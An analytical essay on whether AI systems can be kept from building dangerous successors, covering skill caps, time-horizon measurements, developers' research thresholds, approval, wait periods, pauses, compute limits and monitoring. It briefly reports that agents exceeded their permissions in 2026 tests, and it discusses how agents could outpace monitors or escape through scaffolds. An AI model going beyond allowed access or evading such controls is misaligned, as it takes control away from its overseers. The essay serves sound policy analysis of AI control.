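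A system that had never learned to code could still do most of what people ask chatbots to do, such as hold a conversation, translate a letter, teach a child fractions or comment on a draft. Noticing that a pupil adds the denominators, for example, doesn't require a program. The system might reason somewhat worse for never having read code, since programs are full of explicit logic, but it would still be useful.

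Prediction systems would also survive. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It has been very useful to biologists, but it cannot write text or training programs, and its users have to supply the questions, the surrounding code and the experiments. Whether a prediction system helps build new AI depends more on what it predicts than on how narrow it is. A system that only predicted which training settings give the lowest loss would be as narrow as AlphaFold, but it would help a great deal in building a successor.

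### Tools instead of replacements

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the most ambitious case for limited AI in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. At present only humans have all three. An AI system that had them could replace people one for one, which is why companies want it so much, but Aguirre expects people to lose control of it. He therefore thinks there is nothing to gain from winning the race to build it, because the AI would be the eventual winner. Governments already forbid or restrict some technologies, such as space weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, and he wants them to do the same for AI that combines all three properties.

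Aguirre denies that this means giving up the benefits. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes building many other forms of AI, all of them tools that people use. The goals he considers most clearly good include curing diseases and producing clean energy. He treats delay as the main drawback of holding back, and asks whether reaching these goals sooner is worth the risk of a technology nobody can control. If the risk is anywhere near as large as he believes, it is reasonable to wait some years longer for a cure. The argument is weaker for people who are ill now, and for anyone who thinks the risk is small.

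Aguirre's three properties don't single out coding. A system that is brilliant at software and works for days without supervision, but knows nothing else, would have high intelligence and autonomy but low generality. It might still be able to build a system with all three. To prevent that, Aguirre's approach would need to further limit the subject or autonomy of some permitted tools. An obvious candidate is the autonomous programmer, the tool customers want most.

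*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, proposes a "Scientist AI", an intelligent system without agency that would explain the world but not act in it. One part would propose theories that account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with an honest estimate of how uncertain each answer is. A chemist could ask which of 40 compounds is most likely to bind to a protein, learn that the best candidate has a 30% chance, and decide whether to test it.

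The authors also want to keep such a system from acquiring goals by accident. One method is to give it a training objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the real world. Another is to ask it only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. If people read a forecast of a bank run, they may rush to withdraw their money and make it come true, so a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts. Asking the counterfactual question removes the advantage of such forecasts.

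Nothing in this design makes a Scientist AI bad at machine learning. One of its three main uses is to help people build even smarter AI systems more safely, a task the authors consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. The argument for using a Scientist AI instead is good, because a system with no goals of its own has no reason to give its successor a hidden purpose. But a scaffold could turn even a system that only answers questions into an agent. The people in charge of a Scientist AI would have to prevent that by restricting how it is used, because it would still have the skill to do the work.

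## Is there a level of coding skill that is useful but too low to build a successor?

A developer that can't remove only its system's machine-learning skill could instead limit the system's skill at all kinds of programming. The system would still write code but fail at hard jobs, and the developer would hope that building a dangerous successor is one of them.

Let $u$ be the lowest level of coding skill at which a system is worth having, and $b$ the lowest level at which it can build a dangerous successor. A cap at level $c$ works only if

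$$u \le c < b.$$

Let $u$ be the lowest level of coding skill that makes a system worth having, and $b$ the lowest level that lets it build a dangerous successor. If $u$ is below $b$, the developer can pick a level between them. Otherwise, every system worth having can also build a dangerous successor. Bostrom's doubts about stunting, or deliberately limiting a system's abilities, amount to a claim that $u$ is only slightly below $b$ or not below it at all.

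Useful coding work and building a successor both take coding skill, but they may require different levels of it. A waiter in Paris and a translator of French contracts both need French, but the waiter can start work years earlier. So the objection that coding is both the most valuable skill and the one that builds successors is incomplete unless it also claims that the two uses need about the same level of skill.

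Both thresholds can move while the system stays the same. The skill level customers will pay for depends on what else they could buy, and the level needed to build a successor depends on the tools, computing power and published methods the system can use.

### Skill measured in minutes and hours

The most widely used scale of coding skill is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which one can write as

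$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of 100 minutes and, for simplicity, $\beta = 1$. It would repair a web form that takes an engineer 20 minutes about 83% of the time, and finish a ten-hour job about 14% of the time.

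The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The people METR hires start each task without background knowledge, so they take longer than an engineer who works on the same program every day. METR's tasks cover ordinary software, machine learning and computer security, so a horizon doesn't show how good a model is at working on training code in particular.

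### What sold before agents could post-train

The table compares Anthropic's models by horizon, revenue and success at post-training. METR (2026) published the first three horizons in January, and Cotra (2026) reports the one for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The ranges are confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Anthropic's revenue | Post-training result |
|---|---|---|---|
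| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) | $386 million in 2024 | not in PostTrainBench |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 101 minutes (58 to 170) | run rate above $5 billion in August 2025 | not in PostTrainBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) | $4.59 billion in 2025 | 17.1% on PostTrainBench |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 | 23.2% on PostTrainBench |
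| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | no comparable figure | about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | matched the vendor's model in Athanor |

METR corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, too little to matter here.

By August 2025, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of more than $5 billion a year from models with horizons of one to two hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the earliest Claude model that Rank and colleagues tested, came out a month later. It scored 9.9% on PostTrainBench, barely better than the untrained models. Zhou and colleagues believe that their October 2026 campaign, Athanor, was the first in which agents matched a vendor's general-purpose post-training. If so, models were already earning billions of dollars over a year before the first published case of agents doing this part of building a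 successor as well as professionals.

Over that year, the time horizon rose about sevenfold from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 was still far behind the official models on PostTrainBench. The skill needed for such a rise depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Opus 4 was already past 30 minutes, so the sevenfold rise was a substantial improvement.

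Customers also buy systems that are much less reliable than their benchmark scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside two AI companies to estimate how long a real research task their agents can complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and, after allowing for vague instructions and broken tools, 16 at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six were among the best models on sale in late 2026, so $u$ is evidently well below the skill of a competent employee.

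OpenAI's latest pair of models suggests that there is still some room between useful coding skill and the skill needed to build a successor. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. Its policy requires stronger safeguards for models that reach its AI research threshold, a set level of ability to speed up AI development. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's judgement that Astra meets this threshold and Sol doesn't. Yet IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that Sol came within half a percentage point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost per task.

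A customer who wants ordinary programs therefore gives up very little by choosing the model below the threshold. But OpenAI set the threshold and ran the tests itself, and falling short doesn't mean that Sol can't build a successor. The threshold concerns speeding up AI development, and a model below it might still be able to post-train an open model on its own.

### Was the gap really that wide?

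The dates in the table are when people published results, and agents may have had the ability earlier. Athanor's agents had far more computing power and better tools than those in PostTrainBench, and nobody has published a run of Athanor with a model from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 would probably have done better in Athanor than on PostTrainBench, and perhaps much better. The gap between earning billions and matching the vendor could therefore be several months shorter than it appears in the table.

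The horizons are also too uncertain for a developer to use as a cap. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours to 66. If horizons double every four months, that range covers more than 14 months of progress, so a developer that wanted to stay below 12 hours couldn't tell whether it had passed the limit a few months ago. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the uncertainty to having few tasks that long and to human times that are often guesses. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set.

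A single release can also take skill past a cap. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its time horizon was more than twice as long. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

Scaffolds are a bigger problem for the two-threshold argument. The models of 2025 could already put an existing model in a loop with a score to maximize, so for this kind of successor $b$ was never above $u$. People were protected in 2025 because the models available to put in a scaffold were weak. As stronger models become available, a system with the same modest coding skill can assemble a stronger successor. A cap on coding skill can't prevent this unless it is so strict that the system can't write a simple loop, and few programmers would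 pay for such a system.

The gap may also be wider than the table suggests. A small model like Athanor's is unlikely to overpower anybody, and if a dangerous successor must at least match the best existing models, agents may still be some way from building one. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding longer tasks and a few that require judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

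Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the same update credits GPT-6 Astra with completing checkable tasks that take people about a working week. He also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. So judgement is improving too, and a cap that relied on models lacking judgement might not last long, though there are too few judgement tasks to tell how long.

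The evidence indicates that an AI with useful coding skill would need much more skill to train a frontier model without human help, somewhat more to post-train a small model, and no more to build a scaffold.

### What brings the builder's threshold down

A capped model can become a better builder after its release, without retraining, if someone writes a better scaffold (the software around the model). METR saw a mild effect from changing the software when it moved its tests to a new system. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. On PostTrainBench, Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.1% in Google's scaffold and 14.9% in an open-source one, while Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in both. A developer setting the cap can test its model only in scaffolds that already exist, not in those people will write later.

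Such tools can improve quickly. After each Athanor campaign, Zhou and colleagues searched the agents' records for slow steps, confusing commands and repeated workarounds, and improved the tools to remove them. The cap therefore needs a margin. If a developer holds its model to a quarter of the horizon it considers dangerous, and better tools double the model's horizon every year, the margin will be gone after two years.

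Running many copies is another way to get more out of a limited model. The model above with a 14% chance of finishing a ten-hour job would have a 79% chance of finishing it at least once in ten tries if the tries were independent. In practice they aren't fully independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition helps only on the tasks with mixed results, and only if there is a way to tell a success from a failure.

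Dividing the work helps more. METR points out that 1,000 separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 workers could each do one. Post-training is partly like this, since agents can try many recipes at once and merge the results. In Athanor, every new best model after the 21st hour combined training done by several agents, though one agent with all 32 GPUs might have done as well. A limit on the length of job that one agent can do is therefore a weaker limit on what a group of agents can build.

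People can also supply what the agents lack. OpenAI reports that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 29% of those that involve building environments for training and testing models. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day.

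In a survey of 101 of OpenAI's research staff, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's members for three months, or 30% of its computing, to keep their best coding agents. They also credited people with most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. So agents that can't build a frontier successor alone are already very valuable to people who are building one. A cap on coding skill just below the level needed to build a successor independently would leave that help in place. To remove it, the developer would have to set the cap far lower, probably below the level of late-2025 models.

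### A cap that only one company keeps

The other threshold, $u$, rises as competitors improve. A capped system that fixed 20-minute bugs in 2025 will still fix them in 2027, but customers may no longer pay for it if another company's system can do jobs that take several days.

Suppose a company freezes its best model's horizon at today's level while the frontier keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal gives from METR's update. After a year, its rivals' horizons are about ten times as long. The company doesn't keep its old customers at the old price either, because other developers give away open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these were about four months behind the frontier. By that estimate, about four months after the freeze, customers could download a model that is as good as the capped one but not subject to the cap.

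Open-weight models may be further behind at building AI than at ordinary programming. The best one on PostTrainBench in March 2026, GLM 5, scored 13.9%, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 from November, so it was four to six months behind. Two others, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did no better than the untrained models, although Rank and colleagues note that they do well on other benchmarks. But each of these models was run only once, in a scaffold where GPT-5.1 Codex Max lost more than half its score. Even if the true lag is twice Epoch's estimate, one company's cap would delay public access to a given level of successor-building skill by only eight months.

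Naam's figures suggest that the commercial loss would come more slowly than the horizons imply. He found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents complete reliably grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If customers' work is as messy as OpenAI's, a year-old model might still do much of it acceptably. But its seller would have to charge less for it, which a company with large fixed costs may not be able to afford.

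Anthropic is in that position. Understanding AI calculates that its annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to earn back what it has committed to spend on computing. Its revenue for all of 2025 was less than a third of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that growth came from better sales and wider adoption, but a company that had capped its models at their mid-2025 level would surely have missed most of it.

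Companies would lose less from a cap if they adopted it together. If every company kept to the same cap, customers would have nothing better to switch to, and $u$ would stop rising. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and US President Donald Trump did not, according to The Indian Express. But a slowdown is a weaker commitment than a permanent cap, and companies can endorse one before they have to give up any sales.

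### Stopping other people's dangerous AI

So far, "useful" has meant that customers would pay for the system. But some people who worry about AI expect a careless developer to eventually build something catastrophic, and they want safe AI to help prevent that. This could require far more skill than repairing a payroll program.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that an AI system weak enough to be harmless couldn't stop others from building a dangerous one. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), he reasons that one group's restraint doesn't prevent others from building a dangerous system later, so somebody has to do something large enough to stop them, which he calls a pivotal act. His stand-in example is an AI that destroys all the GPUs in the world. A system able to do that would have to be extremely capable, so its operators couldn't count on weakness to keep it safe. He claims that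 nobody has found a "pivotal weak act", one that a harmlessly weak system could perform, because none exists. He adds that if such an act needed so little ability, people could probably do it now without AI.

The argument is convincing about a single act that one AI performs against everyone else's wishes, because a system strong enough to disable every rival's hardware is also strong enough to build a successor or do without one. The argument is less convincing as a claim about every way of preventing catastrophe.

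The best reply to Yudkowsky is *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thinks the search for a single pivotal act is misguided, because AI systems can lower the risk gradually by advancing safety research, convincingly demonstrating the danger, and taking opportunities that a hostile system would otherwise exploit. None of these has to save the world by itself, so no single system needs the power to do so.

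However, the reply doesn't show that systems below $b$ can do enough of this work. In Anthropic's experiments with automated safety research, the agents made progress by training models, the same skill needed to build successors. A cap strict enough to remove that skill would probably have prevented the research too.

Some protective work takes less coding skill than building a successor. A system that can do one-hour programming jobs could repair security holes in hospital and power-grid software, which would leave a dangerous AI with fewer ways to do damage. It could also write the software that inspectors need to check what a data center is running. Human programmers can already do both, as Yudkowsky could point out, but there are too few of them to check millions of old programs. Thousands of copies of a cheap system could do a lot of work that people would never get to.

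None of that stops a determined company from training a dangerous model. Governments could stop it by inspecting data centers and restricting chip sales, neither of which requires a superhuman AI. A capped system would make this work cheaper, but governments would still have to decide to do it. If they imposed the same limits on every developer, a capped system would only need to be useful to its customers, because it would no longer have to prevent anyone else's dangerous AI.

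## Can limits on computing, permission and autonomy replace a limit on skill?

A developer can restrict what a system does with its coding skill without reducing the skill itself. An agent that maintains payroll software doesn't need GPUs, so its developer can run it on machines that have none. An agent that trains models could get a fixed number of GPU-hours and need a person's approval before each run. These limits separate payroll work from model training far more cleanly than filtering a model's training data could, because they depend on the equipment a job needs, regardless of the model's skills.

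The weakness of limits on computing, permission and autonomy is that the AI still has the skill, so the limits have to hold every time. During tests in 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what their developers had permitted, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### An AI that doesn't improve itself

Safety theorists have described a powerful system that stays out of AI development. According to Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, people would build it from algorithms they understand, and it would not substantially modify itself. It might get its power from a very large computing cluster instead. The builders would continuously watch its processes and the problems it was trying to solve. This would make many safety problems much simpler, including how to keep a system's restraint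 in place while it changes itself.

A system barred from improving itself lacks whatever ability self-improvement would have added, and nobody knew when the article appeared whether such a system could keep up with less cautious rivals. METR estimates that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This suggests that an otherwise identical company that kept AI out of its research would make, very roughly, seven months' worth of Anthropic's progress in a year.

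A developer can't get this property just by intending it. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic differently, so they built calculators from the materials around them. A system that would prefer to think differently might do something similar, as when a coding agent that is slow at sorting bug reports trains a small model to sort them. Constant supervision would catch most such cases, but according to the article, it might miss some.

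One commenter on the article sees no meaningful difference between a system that modifies itself and AI systems that design AI. The commenter thinks the real danger is systems that are very good at building AI but much worse at keeping it under control. The reply is that training does improve a neural network, but by a known procedure, so people can still follow what is going on. The rule targets changes that leave people unable to understand the system.

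Athanor's agents would have passed that test because they used only known methods, yet they built a model about as good as the vendor's. Requiring known algorithms gives little protection against a successor that uses one to pursue a crude score. The ban on self-improvement would also have to cover building other systems.

The commenter also argues that a ban adds little, because developers whose system builds others against their wishes have already lost control of it. That is a fair point about disobedient systems, but an obedient one can build a dangerous successor if someone asks it to, and a limit on use can prevent that.

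### What a threshold requires

The leading developers don't forbid AI to work on AI. Their AI research thresholds only commit them to extra precautions.

Anthropic has changed the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy several times. In March 2025, it split the threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically accelerating progress, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

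As Zinner explains, there are now two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could do the work of the company's entire research and engineering staff at a price that competes with their salaries. The other is two years' worth of normal progress in a single year. The company compares its pace with what it would expect without much AI help, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

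Anthropic clarified in April that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold, because the threshold concerns the abilities of AI systems overall. Under Greenblatt's rule, which combines labor with computing power, researchers would have to get about 3.5 times as much done to double the speed of research.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have two levels. The table describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026.

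| Policy | What reaches the threshold | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.3, May 2026) | A model that could replace the whole research staff, or AI-driven progress at twice the normal pace | Pursue the relevant goals on a public safety roadmap |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model that helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Strong security controls |
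| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, for example progress sustained at five times the 2024 pace | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | Stronger security and a review of the case for safety |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost | Still stronger security and a review of the case for safety |

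None of these policies requires a developer to make a model worse at AI research. OpenAI's upper level comes closest because it pauses development, but it doesn't remove any skill. A developer can also still sell a model that reaches a threshold. OpenAI did so with GPT-6.2 Astra after judging that it met the AI research threshold. The original Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards, as its *Path to Astra* describes.

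Anthropic's obligations are looser for AI research than for weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to a specific minimum level of protection against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. For automated research, it commits only to pursue goals it calls "ambitious but achievable". One goal is to record critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. This would directly help catch an agent building something it shouldn't. Anthropic also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

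Some of the goals have little to do with successors. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of them on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The goal was about chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it did nothing to restrict AI research.

### A threshold met in advance

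Anthropic mentioned its own threshold in three versions of its prospectus within about two weeks. In the first, on 26 October 2026, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 9 November Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. The company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The next day it told investors in its prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner, who compared the documents, points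 out that they are consistent, since the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the research is heading.

Deciding in advance makes sense because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already over, and the safeguards come late. But outsiders can't check undisclosed forecasts. Anthropic didn't tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the material it kept METR from publishing.

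Even past acceleration is hard to measure. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which thought the July models might already have crossed that threshold, calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it. A factor of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, while the confidence interval for the speedup in Anthropic's capability index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too imprecise to establish when the company crosses it.

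The determination had few immediate consequences visible to outsiders. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, co-founder Sam McCandlish had already promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy and on new safety measures.

### Who approves the experiments?

Anthropic had told investors that it didn't expect to be able to safely leave building frontier models to Claude alone, and UA.News adds that it was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. OpenAI similarly wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

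The simplest way to preserve control would be to have people approve research decisions, but the protection depends on which decisions they approve. Athanor's agents ran 500 jobs in 104 hours. If a person spent ten minutes approving each job, that would take 83 hours, or about ten working days for a campaign that lasted a little over four days. Approving only the changes of method would take well under a day in total, but the person would miss smaller choices. The best idea in the campaign was to change how a quarter of the practice answers were produced, which would look like a minor setting on an approval form.

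Requiring human approval probably reduces quality very little at the moment, since people are still better than agents at choosing research directions. A researcher who stops an agent from giving up on a good idea after five hours has improved the project. As agents' judgement improves, approval will still cause delays but benefit the research less, and companies will be tempted to drop it. People may also approve things they don't understand. Anthropic warned investors that it could "lose visibility" into parts of its development, to the point where no group of people could easily understand or control them.

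### Two weeks before a model may help

On 30 November Amodei announced a limit on when a model may do AI research. After training a new frontier model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. He recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this speed limit as one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and slower frontier development in general.

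At today's pace the wait would cost very little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research $g$ times as fast as the old one did, a wait of $w$ days costs

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

days of progress. With $g = 1.2$, a 14-day wait costs 2.3 days and a 90-day wait costs 15. (The value of $g$ is only an illustration.) A longer wait could still keep researchers well behind the newest model. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026, as The Indian Express reports, so under a 90-day wait the next one or two models would have been ready before the first could help.

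The rule would matter most if AI systems began to build their successors on their own. If each generation could build the next in three days, there could be about 120 generations in a year without a wait. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about 21, and a 90-day wait to about four, giving people much more time to notice that something was wrong. The wait would therefore help protect against a runaway loop, even if it hardly slows ordinary research.

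The rule has gaps, though. Frontier pretraining takes weeks or months, so a loop that runs in days would have to rely on smaller changes, such as better scaffolds, and a new scaffold may not count as a new frontier model. The rule also exempts alignment, security and safety work. That is reasonable, but Anthropic's experiments in automated safety research consisted largely of training models. An agent could spend the two weeks practicing the skill the rule is meant to limit, and some of what it learned would help build stronger models.

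In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Jeremy Howard proposes that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use that model to develop frontier AI, while everyone else still could. A rival could then advance the frontier by using the top model to build a better one, so Howard is wrong to claim that the frontier would by definition not advance. The rule might stop a company from using its lead to extend it, which seems to be Howard's main concern. He doesn't want to slow self-improvement, and would prefer to open it up to as many people as possible.

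### Pauses and cut cables

A pause is the bluntest limit on use because it stops both people and agents from continuing the work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Until stricter controls were in place, it also stopped certain work in which models could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost" in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

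Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision. The company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

None of this makes an existing model less skilled. A pause is useful for the work people do during it. If they fix the holes an agent could escape through, the same skill becomes less dangerous, but if they only wait, the danger returns when training resumes. Amodei opposes a complete stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

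OpenAI's controls on running agents may have a more lasting effect. On 18 November the company published rules for models at each stage from research to public release. It trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet anyway. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

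Somebody still has to give that order, and the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. That is fast enough to interrupt most training runs, but an agent can write a scaffold around an existing model in less time. The lack of an internet connection is better protection against this kind of successor, the cheapest to build, because it keeps the agent from reaching a model on somebody else's computers.

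The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing bill, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that applied to all of OpenAI's research computing, the same chips would do about 83% as much research as before. Greenblatt's rule implies that research would go about 8% more slowly. A company might give up half its revenue by abandoning coding, so an 8% slowdown is worth accepting, provided the monitoring works.

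### How much computing is too much?

Limits on computing can be enforced without knowing what an agent is trying to do. An agent with no GPUs and no money to rent any can't train a large model, however well it understands machine learning. Governments could apply the same idea to companies by inspecting data centers or requiring a license for large training runs.

A limit on computing works best at the largest scale. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. If a GPU does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, that is about 7 million GPU-hours, or 3,200 GPUs running for 90 days. A training run of that size needs a large building, a lot of electricity and chips from one of very few suppliers, so it would be hard to hide and almost as hard to disguise as something else.

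Post-training a small model falls far below any such limit. Athanor's campaign used about 3,100 GPU-hours and cost about $11,800. To cover it, a government would have to lower the limit by a factor of more than 2,000. The limit would then apply to work that takes 32 GPUs four days, or one GPU about four months. Many universities and ordinary companies use that much computing for harmless purposes, and no regulator could inspect them all.

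A more capable successor would need more computing, but perhaps not enough to be noticeable. If the computing needed for post-training rises in proportion to a model's size, repeating Athanor's campaign on an open model 100 times as large would take about 310,000 GPU-hours, which would cost nearly $1 million. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but it is still less than a twentieth of the limit.

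The builder can stay so far below the computing limit because someone else has already done most of the computing. The developer of Athanor's base model had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which took roughly 200 times as many operations as the agents' whole campaign. A rule could cover people who post-train a large open model by counting the earlier computing towards their total. But inspectors would see only a few GPUs at work and couldn't tell what was running on them. A limit on training would have to apply before the developer publishes the base model, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

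A scaffold needs no training. The agent that sets prices in an umbrella shop uses negligible computing, since it sends one request a week to a model on somebody else's servers. A limit on computing can only restrict how many copies of the agent run and how long they work. The company that supplies the model can easily enforce such a limit, but an open model has no supplier to enforce it.

Inside a frontier company, computing limits could slow the loop between better models and faster research. METR concluded that faster growth in computing did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so holding that growth steady would not undo it. Cutting computing could, at a high price. Under Greenblatt's rule, if AI doubles what researchers get done, the company would have to reduce its research computing by a factor of

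$$2^{0.55/0.45} \approx 2.3$$

to bring research back to its old speed. No company would do this voluntarily while its rivals kept their chips, but a government that controlled the supply of chips could impose it on all of them.

### Checking from outside

Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they can't tell from outside which model wrote a line of code, or whether a company let its newest model work on a training run on the thirteenth day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's promises, since nobody outside the company can verify when pretraining would have started, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. The October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The blog quotes Amodei's own view that nobody should trust self-regulation by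 large technology companies "as a complete solution".

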